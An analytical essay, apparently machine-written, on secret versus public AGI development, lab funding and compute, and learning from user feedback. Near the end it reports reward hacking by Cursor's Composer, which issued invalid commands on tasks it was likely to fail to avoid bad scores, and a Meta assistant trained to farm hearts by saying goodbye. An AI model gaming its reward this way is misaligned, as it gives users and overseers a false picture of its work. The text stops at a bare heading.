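# Developing AGI in Secret or Through Public Releases: How the Choice Affects a Lab's Chances of Success

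## The claim, the counterclaim and what counts as success

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and the best known sell weaker systems along the way, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Some developers think a lab could instead work for years without selling anything and release only the finished system. Their opponents answer that public products bring in money and feedback, make the systems safer and give everyone else time to prepare. The dispute is partly about engineering and business and partly about what a lab is trying to achieve, because a choice can greatly improve a company's own chances of success while barely changing the world's chances of a good outcome.

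### Five more years in the building

In The Atlantic's *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company could have "just built this in our building here for five more years" and ended up with "something jaw-dropping". He did not regret releasing ChatGPT in November 2022 instead. He thought that secrecy would have left the public unprepared for the shock that followed, an outcome he found "deeply unpleasant to imagine". He wanted people to have time to get used to a powerful new intelligence before it changed their work and their relationships.

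Altman's remark is weak evidence that secrecy works. He did not say that the jaw-dropping thing would have been AGI, or who would have paid for the five years, and nobody can check what would have happened if OpenAI had worked in secret. The remark also flatters the company a little, since it makes the release look generous.

Altman's later comments in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) fit badly with his earlier claim. He thanked the company's users and customers, without whom "we would just be a technology in a lab", and added that the work would not have reached its present level without them. Perhaps he was thinking of commercial reach. But if he meant that customers also advanced the research, then five more years of private work would have produced less than he suggested in 2023. *Ten years* also describes OpenAI's actual policy, iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually stronger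 systems so that the lab and society learn from each. Altman remembered the policy as "quite controversial at the time" and thought it had since become the industry standard.

### The straight shot

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, took part in the brief removal of Altman in November 2023 and left in 2024. In June of that year he started Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) to build superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best people in nearly every field and a more distant goal than AGI. SSI calls itself the world's first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product", meaning that, unlike OpenAI, it plans to release no product until the final system exists. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says the company has promised to sell nothing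 before it achieves superintelligence.

Other labs besides SSI have no commercial product. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 research labs founded over two years, of which fewer than 35 per cent had released anything commercial. Most of these labs are young, though, so those without a product may still plan to release one.

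Sutskever is less certain about the plan than his company's website implies. He answered "Maybe" when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him, in the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, whether SSI still meant to go straight for superintelligence.

He argues that the plan would insulate the lab from market pressure. A company in the market has to join what he called the rat race, which "exposes you to difficult trade-offs". A lab with no customers can ignore those pressures, do the research and come out when it is ready.

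He gave two reasons why SSI might change course. The first was pragmatic, that timelines might turn out to be long. He did not explain why that matters, but a lab without revenue depends on its investors to keep funding it, and later in the conversation he guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Investors might wait five years without a release, but they are less likely to wait 20. The second reason was that he saw value in people being able to see powerful AI in the world. A reader may find an essay about what AI will do interesting, but in his view watching an AI do it is "incomparable".

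This second reason seemed to matter more to Sutskever as the interview went on. He said that he had come to place "more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance". He argued that future AI is hard to imagine, even for most of the people who build it, so a lab has to show it to people. He predicted that as AI became visibly powerful, fierce competitors would start to cooperate on safety, governments and the public would want to act, and AI companies would become much more paranoid. Altman had made a similar argument to The Atlantic two years earlier. But Sutskever hedged, saying that his change of mind "may back-propagate into the plans of our company".

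Patel had objected that engineers make aircraft and software safer mostly by correcting failures that turn up in use. Sutskever replied, separately from his change of mind, that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the open question was which system to release first. He pictured SSI's product as something like a superintelligent fifteen-year-old, very eager and knowing little, who becomes a programmer or a doctor and learns on the job. If that picture is right, a system that its lab never released would not reach its full ability.

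Roetzer, a commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, read too much into the remark about gradual release in taking it as a sign that SSI was drifting towards OpenAI's policy. If a lab releases a superintelligence in stages, the first AI it shows the public is still extremely capable, whereas iterative deployment starts with weak systems. Sutskever's sentence about deploying "in advance" does come close to OpenAI's position, but in it he did not commit SSI to doing so.

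SSI may already be changing its plan. In August 2026 Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that SSI investor Gavin Baker expected the company to launch its first language model by early the following week, and that other backers were thought to be pressing for signs of a product. Sutskever kept silent. In October Singh was still quoting the pledge of one goal and one product from SSI's website. Baker's prediction doesn't establish that SSI launched a model, and the straight shot remains the company's stated plan.

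### AGI, release and degrees of secrecy

People who argue about whether a secret lab could build AGI often mean different things by the term. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles still online in August 2026, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it as systems "generally smarter than humans". A set of systems might meet the first definition but not the second if it did most paid work better than people but lacked skills that nobody pays much for. The first definition also requires only "most" work, which is a lower bar than nearly all of it.

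Sutskever dislikes the term "AGI" for another reason. He told Patel that a human being would not count as an AGI by the usual definitions, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. He would rather aim for a mind that can learn every job than one that already knows how to do them all.

How much of the race is left depends on how AGI is defined. When OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people would one day see the model as the early stages of AGI, though he left readers to judge for themselves. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails* reported the remark and cautioned that AGI has no generally agreed definition. If Brockman is right, a lab with products has more or less reached AGI first, and the argument about AGI is close to settled.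 A closed lab still has time if we use Sutskever's standard and his guess of 5 to 20 years.

A lab releases a system when it lets outsiders use it, whether through a product such as ChatGPT, through an interface that lets developers build on the model, or by letting anyone download the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are enough to run it. Disclosure means telling outsiders what a system can do or how the lab tested it, which a lab can do without releasing anything. Altman did so, loosely, when he told The Atlantic about a dangerous AI that OpenAI had built and would never release. More formally, OpenAI announced late in 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, that it would publish its models' progress over time in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although it regarded the figures as competitively sensitive.

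Then there is internal deployment, the use of a system inside the company that built it, including for further AI research. The time between a capability existing inside a lab and its reaching the public is the internal-public gap. A lab with popular products can have such a gap too, so "secret" and "public" labs differ less sharply than the words suggest. Secrecy comes in degrees, roughly these:

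- A hidden project. Outsiders do not know that anyone is trying.
- A known lab with hidden work and no product. SSI fits here. Its name, offices and main investors are public, but its website holds little beyond a 223-word mission statement. By JNS's account the company discourages staff from mentioning it on LinkedIn and has job candidates leave their phones in a cage that blocks signals.
- A lab that discloses without releasing. It might publish research or test results while nobody outside can use the system.
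- A lab that releases some systems and holds back others. It may sell a weaker model while its own staff use a stronger one, or open the strongest only to approved testers.
- A lab that releases each system about as soon as it works, perhaps with the weights and the research behind it.

Everyone in the field knew that OpenAI existed, so Altman's five years in the building could not have been a hidden project and would have looked more like SSI. OpenAI has never been fully open either. In its Charter, it said it expected to publish less of its research over time because of safety and security concerns.

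### Whose success counts

Suppose a lab never builds AGI, but another company builds it safely using methods the first lab developed. Has the first lab succeeded?

Under its Charter, OpenAI can succeed without building AGI itself. Its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The company intends to try to build AGI, but will also consider the mission "fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

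That promise may bind OpenAI less than it once did. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the mission and expressed its broad version when he wrote that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone". He expected periods of working with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems, but he did not repeat the promise to stop and assist. Fortune (2026) also counted six changes to the mission's wording across nine annual tax filings, and the 2025 filing no longer mentioned safety.

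SSI describes a narrow mission on its website. It calls safe superintelligence "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap", and its short statement contains nothing about helping another company get there. Sutskever, the founder, takes a wider view. He told Patel that several very powerful AIs would most likely appear at roughly the same time, that things could go well for quite some time if the first few of them cared about sentient life, and that he saw SSI as "an attempt to be a voice and a participant".

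### The odds, written out

The difference between the missions becomes clearer with a little algebra. Assume that someone builds AGI. Let p be the chance that a given lab builds it first, q the chance that things go well if that lab is first, and h the chance that they go well if someone else is. Then the chance that the broad mission succeeds is

P = p·q + (1 − p)·h

The first term covers the futures in which the lab builds AGI first, and the second covers all the others. The narrow mission requires the lab itself to build AGI safely, so its probability of success is only the first term, p·q. The value of p depends on whether the lab can build AGI at all and whether it does so before anyone else. Altman's remark about the five years is relevant only to whether the lab can build it.

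In an example with invented numbers, a lab that releases products instead of working in secret raises its chance of being first from 5 to 25 per cent, because releases bring it money and users. The releases also make its rivals hurry and take less care, which lowers h from 0.4 to 0.35.

| Invented example | p | q | h | Narrow odds, p·q | Broad odds, P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
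| Releases | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.4125 |

By the narrow measure, the lab's chance of winning, releases do much better than secrecy, raising it from 5 to 25 per cent. By the broad measure, the chance that the future goes well, they make almost no difference. A future is 20 points more likely to go well if the lab wins than if a rival does (0.6 against 0.4), so shifting 20 points of probability from rivals to the lab adds 0.04. But a rival still wins in the remaining 75 per cent of futures, and releases make those futures 5 points less likely to go well, which subtracts 0.0375. The net gain is 0.0025.

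The two options are so close that a small change in h can determine which has the better broad odds. If the rivals' haste had lowered h to 0.34 instead of 0.35, the broad odds with releases would have been 0.405, and secrecy would have been the better choice. If releases had instead given society time to prepare and raised h to 0.45, the broad odds would have been 0.4875. The narrow odds are 0.15 in both cases, so a lab that looks only at its own chances could not tell them apart.

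The formula can also be written as P = h + p·(q − h). A higher p helps the broad mission only if q is greater than h, that is, if the lab would handle AGI better than whoever would otherwise build it. When the likely winner is at least as careful, racing against it gains nothing by the broad measure and may do harm. OpenAI's promise to stop and assist follows this reasoning. But few people start an AI company believing that their rivals are more responsible, so this comparison is where a lab is most likely to fool itself.

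For a lab with little chance of being first, h matters far more than q. When p is 0.05, one extra point of h adds 0.95 of a point to the broad odds, while one extra point of q adds 0.05, a ratio of 19 to 1. Even when p is 0.25, the ratio is 3 to 1. If such a lab sincerely holds the broad mission, it should worry more about how its conduct affects other labs' systems than about its own system.

The formula assumes that AGI arrives, but OpenAI wrote late in 2026 that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. The sum has no term for a future in which nobody builds it, though that can be a good outcome. The formula also assumes that the first builder determines what happens next. Sutskever expects several builders close together, and OpenAI says it prefers a field of many successful companies to a race with a "sole winner". If several labs do succeed,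 the first will control less than q suggests. The term p·q also counts second place as failure, although nothing in SSI's statement requires the company to be first.

People also disagree about what it means for AGI to "go well". OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says that a future in which a few institutions hold most of the capability and most of the gains is not a good one. By that test, a lab that emerges from years of secrecy as the sole owner of AGI gets a low q almost by definition, however well its system behaves. Someone who asks only that the system stay under human control might give the same lab a high q.

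Most of the disagreement over secrecy and release is about how each affects these three numbers. Money, computing power, staff and lessons from users all change p, as does AI that speeds up the lab's own research, which a closed lab can use as freely as an open one. Leaks and copying change p by letting rivals catch up, and they change h because a rival who copies a method may be more or less careful than its inventor. A release that provokes competitors to speed up lowers p, and it also lowers h if they cut corners to do so. If public use makes systems safer, it raises q, and it also raises h if the lessons spread to other labs. Outside checks can raise q by catching problems the lab missed. Time for society to prepare raises both q and h, because a prepared society will cope better with AGI from any source. Delayed and restricted releases are attempts to keep most of the gain in p while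 reducing the harm to h.

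## Money, computing power and staff without a product

Computing power is the biggest expense for a frontier lab, one that builds the most capable AI systems. Some of it goes to training runs, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data on thousands of chips, and some to experiments, smaller runs that researchers use to decide which ideas are worth training at full size. A lab with customers also pays for inference, running the finished model every time someone sends it a request. Every lab pays researchers and engineers, and a lab with something to sell also pays salespeople.

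The best public information on these costs came in October 2026 from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that free use of Claude took at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of the total, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The two-thirds figure is approximate because Anthropic doesn't explain how it divides its computing costs between these uses.

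A lab can pay for computing power and staff by selling its systems, by finding investors who are willing to wait, or by belonging to a company that earns its money elsewhere, as Google DeepMind does. In practice, these sources overlap. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) points out that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell Claude, while also competing with the company.

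Customers have only recently become a serious source of research money. In the first half of 2025 Anthropic had revenue of $1.16 billion, and Tom's Hardware estimates that it kept about 2 per cent of that after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. That left roughly $23 million towards research computing that cost at least $1.2 billion. A year later revenue was 14 times higher and the company kept 66 per cent of it, or about $10.8 billion, while research computing cost at least $5.9 billion. Until 2025, Anthropic therefore depended on investors almost as completely as SSI does, and its product mainly served to give them confidence in the company.

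Zvi, a commentator who read the whole filing, calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion of it. He also finds that more cash came in than went out during the first half of 2026. The company reported net losses of $104 billion over nine months, but most of that is an accounting charge that reflects its own rising valuation. A lab in this position pays for its current research from sales and keeps its investors' money for later.

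### SSI's eight billion dollars

SSI has had to rely entirely on investors for funding. Singh recounts that it raised $1 billion within four months of its launch in June 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion. Early in 2025 it raised about $2 billion more at a valuation of $30 billion, with some 20 employees. "It's super-high risk," James Cham of the venture firm Bloomberg Beta, which had not invested, said in the report that JNS relayed. By April 2025 the valuation had reached $32 billion. Sutskever told Patel that November that SSI had raised $3 billion in total.

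The next money came from Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI labs use. On 27 July 2026, SSI and NVIDIA (2026) announced a long-term partnership that includes an investment of undisclosed size and access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform. The companies expect the partnership to increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI promised on social media to reach that level within 12 months and added, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling".

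Press reports since then disagree about how much SSI has raised in total. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives "more than $7 billion", a figure from the data company PitchBook. In August, Globes' *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* also gave $7 billion, with about $5 billion of it from Nvidia. Singh, citing The Economist, gives the same figure for Nvidia but a total of $8 billion. According to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, The Information reported that SSI had more than $3 billion before Nvidia invested.

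These figures fit together best if $3 billion came from the first two rounds and about $5 billion from Nvidia, for a total of $8 billion. Leaving out the first $1 billion would give $7 billion. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* puts the earlier funding at only about $2 billion, which looks like the 2025 round alone. Neither company has confirmed the $5 billion, so $8 billion is a best guess. The $32 billion valuation, which several outlets repeated in July 2026, predates Nvidia's investment and may well be outdated.

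Nvidia's investment in SSI is decent evidence that a closed lab can get chips, and weaker evidence that its method works. Nvidia invested after what the announcement calls "rare access into the company's closely guarded research", so people who understand the subject have presumably looked at SSI's results and thought them promising. But Nvidia also had commercial reasons to invest. Globes expects the money to flow back to Nvidia as SSI buys processors, and The Decoder notes that SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips until then, so Nvidia was also winning a customer from a rival. A chipmaker can reasonably back a long shot on terms that would be reckless for an ordinary investor. The promised tenfold increase in computing power is hard to interpret, because SSI has never disclosed how much it had before.

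None of this gives SSI an income. When Patel asked how the company would make money, Sutskever said it was focusing on research and that "the answer to that question will reveal itself".

### How large is the gap in research computing?

Sutskever argued that $3 billion was enough for SSI because other labs, which raise far more, spend much of it on their products. Much of their computing budget is earmarked for inference, they need a large staff of engineers and salespeople, and a good part of their research goes into product features. Once these are subtracted, he said, the difference in what remains for research "becomes a lot smaller".

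Patel objected that, by public estimates, companies like OpenAI were spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, not counting inference. That was more each year than SSI had ever raised. Sutskever did not dispute the figure, but answered that it depends on what a lab does with the money, since his rivals divide their computing power among many lines of work and kinds of data.

The subtraction can be checked against Anthropic's accounts. The comparison below generously assumes that SSI has spent none of the money it has raised and will spend all of it on research computing over two years, leaving nothing for wages. It doubles Anthropic's half-year figures to give a yearly rate.

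| Rival's research computing | Rival, $bn a year | SSI, $bn a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in 2025, Patel's figure | 5–6 | 1.5 | 3.3–4 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 11.9 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic, year to September 2027 (projected) | 47 | 4.0 | 12 |

Sutskever's claim held up fairly well against Anthropic in 2025, when serving customers took up to 44 per cent of Anthropic's computing bill and SSI could nearly have kept pace on research. By 2026 that share had fallen to 27 per cent at most. Anthropic was spending about 4.5 times as much on computing as this idealised SSI, and 3 times as much even without its spending on customers and free users.

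That is still far less than the gap in funds, which is about 18 to 1 ($141 billion against $8 billion). So his conclusion holds, but mainly for a reason he didn't give, which is that Anthropic had spent hardly any of its investors' money. Spending on inference was a much smaller reason.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. If two-thirds of that again goes to training and research, Anthropic will have about $47 billion of research computing, 12 times what SSI could afford. The two-thirds share is an assumption, and Anthropic might need more of the new capacity for customers, but even at half that share the ratio would be about 6 to 1. Under one contract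 alone, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. SSI's entire funding would cover less than three months of those payments.

Sutskever's point about divided effort helps SSI more at the lower of these ratios. At 3 to 1, a small lab that puts everything into one idea can match a rival that splits its research evenly three ways. At 12 to 1, the rival would have to split its research twelve ways for the small lab to match it. A company that works on coding, science, images and safety at once could be that divided, but it can also move its chips to one idea as soon as the idea looks good.

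He has a better point about chips than about money. Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool and says that customers want more than it can supply, so chips that are answering requests can't be used for experiments. The shortage also costs money. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third, on revenue of $17.0 billion. Computing power rented at short notice usually costs more per unit, and a lab without customers never has to rent it to serve them.

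OpenAI has published no comparable accounts because the filing for its own share sale is confidential. Its investors' patience also seems limited. The Insider cites a Financial Times report from April 2026 that some investors had begun to openly doubt its valuation and that Nvidia had cut back a planned $100 billion deal with it. In November, Zvi noted in *AI #193* that OpenAI was struggling to raise funds, though at a very high valuation of $1.25 trillion.

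A lab with revenue can also take on spending commitments that it can meet only if its revenue keeps growing. Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average once delivered, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, more than twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026. Most of the deals are hard to exit, and Anthropic owes Google a minimum amount even if it doesn't use the capacity. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) warns that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending, and that growth slowed in the third quarter. If demand for Claude levels off, Anthropic could be in serious trouble. SSI has no customers, so it doesn't face this risk.

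For now, though, investors are still paying. The share offering and a private sale to business partners were expected to bring Anthropic about $84.6 billion, more than ten times what SSI has raised in total. Zvi reported in *AI #195* in November that the offering was going ahead.

### A new method or a shared one

These ratios matter much less if SSI knows something its rivals don't. Sutskever told Patel that some of the great advances had needed little computing power. AlexNet, the image-recognition network he co-created in 2012, ran on two graphics chips. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips from 2017 for any experiment, which he estimated would equal about two of today's. He argued that a lab trying something different does not need the largest possible scale to prove it. But he conceded that when every lab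 works within the same paradigm, computing power becomes "one of the big differentiators", and more of it helps anyone who wants to build the best system.

Whether a lab without a product has enough money depends mostly on what it takes to reach AGI. If it takes more of what OpenAI and Anthropic already do, a lab with a twelfth of their research computing power will almost certainly get there later. If it takes an idea that nobody else has, $8 billion may be plenty to find that idea.

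Cheap experiments can give a lab a promising method, but the lab needs expensive ones before it can be confident in that method. Patel asked how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer and which was brittle. He said the transformer became the standard only as people tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. The famous examples are also all successes. We remember AlexNet because it kept working when people made it bigger, and nobody keeps a list of the ideas that looked just as good on two chips and then failed.

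SSI seems to agree, since it sought ten times as much computing power as soon as it thought its research was worth scaling. Its plan therefore has a cheap stage followed by an expensive one, which it is now entering. If a larger rival worked out the method now, it could scale the same idea with many more chips.

The cost of the second stage is uncertain. When SSI launched, Transformer's *Ilya Sutskever is betting on very cheap superintelligence* cited a common estimate of $100 billion or more for the computing cluster needed to train AGI with existing methods. It called raising that much without plans for a product "not feasible", so it guessed that Sutskever expected to build AGI for around $10 billion through better algorithms. SSI has since obtained almost that sum. Nobody has yet shown that patient investors will supply $100 billion. The 29 young research labs counted by The Economist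 raised a total of $23 billion, which would pay for about two years of Anthropic's research computing at the rate of early 2026.

Little is known about SSI's method, and nobody outside the company has verified what has been said about it. Sutskever told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb", and has said the research focuses on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. Experts who spoke to Globes speculated that SSI had built a model that updates its weights while it reads, so that it keeps what it learns after a conversation ends. If so, the newspaper added, models would become more efficient and the advantage of size would shrink, which is what SSI needs.

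The other half of Sutskever's bet is that the method the other labs share will, as he told Patel, "go some distance and then peter out". We can't judge this from Anthropic's revenue, because he also expected that companies whose research had stalled could still have "stupendous revenue". A year later, there is no obvious sign that the method is petering out. Zvi reported in *AI #193* that Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A company selling shares benefits from sounding close to a breakthrough, but it can also expect investors to sue if it makes things up.

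### Twenty people, then fifty

Wages would not bankrupt SSI. According to Globes, its staff grew from about 20 in early 2025 to more than 50 by August 2026, including some in Israel. That is up to $160 million in funding per employee. "Deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer," wrote Daniel Levy, a co-founder who now leads the company with Sutskever ("cracked" is slang for extremely good). A lab that sells nothing can stay this small and spend nearly all its money on computing power.

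Keeping staff can be harder. Daniel Gross, one of SSI's three founders and its first chief executive, left for Meta in the summer of 2025, and Sutskever took over his job. Patel asked Sutskever whether Gross would have stayed if SSI had been making breakthroughs. Sutskever replied that Meta had offered to buy SSI while it was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion. He said that he had refused but Gross "in some sense said yes", and was able to enjoy "a lot of near-term liquidity", or wealth he could spend. He added that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta.

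This is one side's account, and his last point leaves open how many people left for other places. But the explanation is plausible, and we can infer little about the research from Gross's exit. He was known more as an entrepreneur and investor than as a scientist, and he could have expected to make a fortune eventually and still preferred a large sum now.

Other closed labs will face the same problem. Their shares may be worth a great deal on paper, but they are hard to sell, and the company has no revenue to support the price. Anthropic's existing shareholders could sell in its public offering. Researchers at a secretive lab also have less published work to show a future employer. If a rival offers cash and fame, the closed lab has to compete chiefly by offering a part in a very ambitious project and the freedom to work on it.

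Some researchers value that freedom highly. According to JNS, OpenAI's turn towards products after ChatGPT's success left Sutskever's team with fewer resources to study the risks of advanced AI. Singh describes a wave of well-known researchers leaving technology giants to found independent labs, some of which put research ahead of quick returns. SSI more than doubled its staff after Gross left.

### Labs that put research first

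Three labs before SSI pursued general intelligence without a product, with quite different outcomes. All three published research, though, and none was as secretive as SSI.

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, had no commercial product when Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Under Google it built AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2019 it lost about £477 million, a rate of loss that few independent start-ups could have survived, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. DeepMind is the best evidence that a lab can do world-class research for years without customers of its own. But it gave up control to a parent that, however patient, could still decide it wanted a product. DeepMind's founders sought more independence for years without getting it, and in 2023 Google merged the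 lab with its other main AI team, Google Brain, and put it to work on Gemini.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit with no parent company or customers. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but it received only about $130 million in donations. With that money it did important work, including the first two GPT models, predecessors of the one behind ChatGPT. Its researchers then found that the models improved as they made them larger. In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making company, saying it would need to invest billions in the coming years, much of it in computing power, and took $1 billion from Microsoft. It released its first commercial product in 2020. Sutskever was chief scientist throughout, so he has already seen one lab find a method cheaply and then learn that it couldn't afford to scale it.

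SSI has much more money than OpenAI had then, and more than Vicarious had, but Vicarious is a worrying precedent. Founded in California in 2010, it also took inspiration from the brain and also meant to build general intelligence by a route that others had neglected. Its backers included Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. In 2013 it announced software that could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to tell people from machines. It later published the method in the journal *Science*, reporting that the system learned from far fewer examples than its competitors needed. The method worked at small scale. Vicarious turned to software for industrial robots, and in 2022 Google's parent company bought it for a reported $100 million, while the rest of the field was scaling up transformers.

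## What a lab learns from its users

Customers give a lab money and a record of what they asked for, what they did with the answer and whether they came back. If that record makes the next model better, a lab with a product has an advantage that SSI can't get from Nvidia. Companies with products have measured a real improvement, but so far it has done more to make models pleasant and convenient than to make them cleverer.

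### Teaching a model when to keep quiet

Cursor makes a code editor. Its Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing a key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor collects an enormous amount of data on which suggestions programmers accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains the model on this data using reinforcement learning (RL), which scores a model's actions and makes high-scoring ones more likely.

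In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p (here just the chance of acceptance), the average score for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 0.25, so training teaches the model to make a suggestion only when it has more than a one-in-four chance of being useful. The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because each update changes what the model suggests. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step, and the cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A closed lab could try this on its own staff, but 50 people would produce few reactions.

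The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model seems to have learned from its users mainly when not to make a suggestion. This helps programmers concentrate, but it is different from learning to program better.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) from live use, turns users' responses into scores, adjusts the model's weights, runs its own tests on the updated model and releases it.

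Cursor measured the gain with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor was testing its own product and published no sample size or margin of error. If the figures are right, these are decent gains for one round of tuning. A company that can repeat them every few hours might improve its model considerably, though nobody knows how soon further rounds would stop helping.

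Composer also learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The training system at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

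Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, because a user who wants working code will notice if they don't get it. As they note, this holds only if the score captures what users want. And the company caught the drop in editing through its own monitoring.

### Meta's hearts and paid judges

Meta tried a cruder signal, the hearts that users of its AI assistant can put on replies. About one reply in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to predict which replies would earn hearts, and used its predictions as a reward alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, with at least a million prompts for each.

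| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model learned to say goodbye because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The most heavily trained version said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Safety scores also fell, partly because people rarely reward a refusal, even an appropriate one. Hearts are so rare that a 28 per cent rise means roughly 280 more per million replies.

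Another team at Meta relied much less on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team improved a model for chatting with invented characters through 15 versions, eight of them after its public launch in July 2024. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8 per cent in how widely people used the characters and 19.4 per cent in how much those people used them.

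The team had millions of real conversations, but its main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies and marked the better one. Users' signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. The team used only two of them, whether a person kept chatting and whether they gave a thumbs-up, and only to help choose training examples.

The team did use its users' requests. It sampled real conversations for annotators to judge and trained on fresh prompts, favouring those on which the model scored badly or inconsistently. When the model kept failing in some way, such as refusing a harmless request or repeating a stock phrase, the team wrote questions about that failure for the annotators and collected new training data to fix it. It set other conversations aside as tests. Over the project, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent.

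The only version that did poorly had overfitted to the reward model, which stood in for human annotators. The reward model preferred this version's replies to its predecessor's 70.7 per cent of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7 per cent of the time on prompts from inside the company. Among actual users who chatted with it, engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. The team now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning of overfitting.

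A lab can also learn what to build from its users' requests. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), Altman recalled that the only solid use businesses found for GPT-3, an earlier model, was writing advertising copy. But developers kept chatting with the models on a page meant for testing them, and OpenAI took this as a sign of demand. Altman acknowledged that the company had been thinking about a chatbot before it sold access to GPT-3, so users encouraged an idea it already had.

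### ChatGPT as a rehearsal

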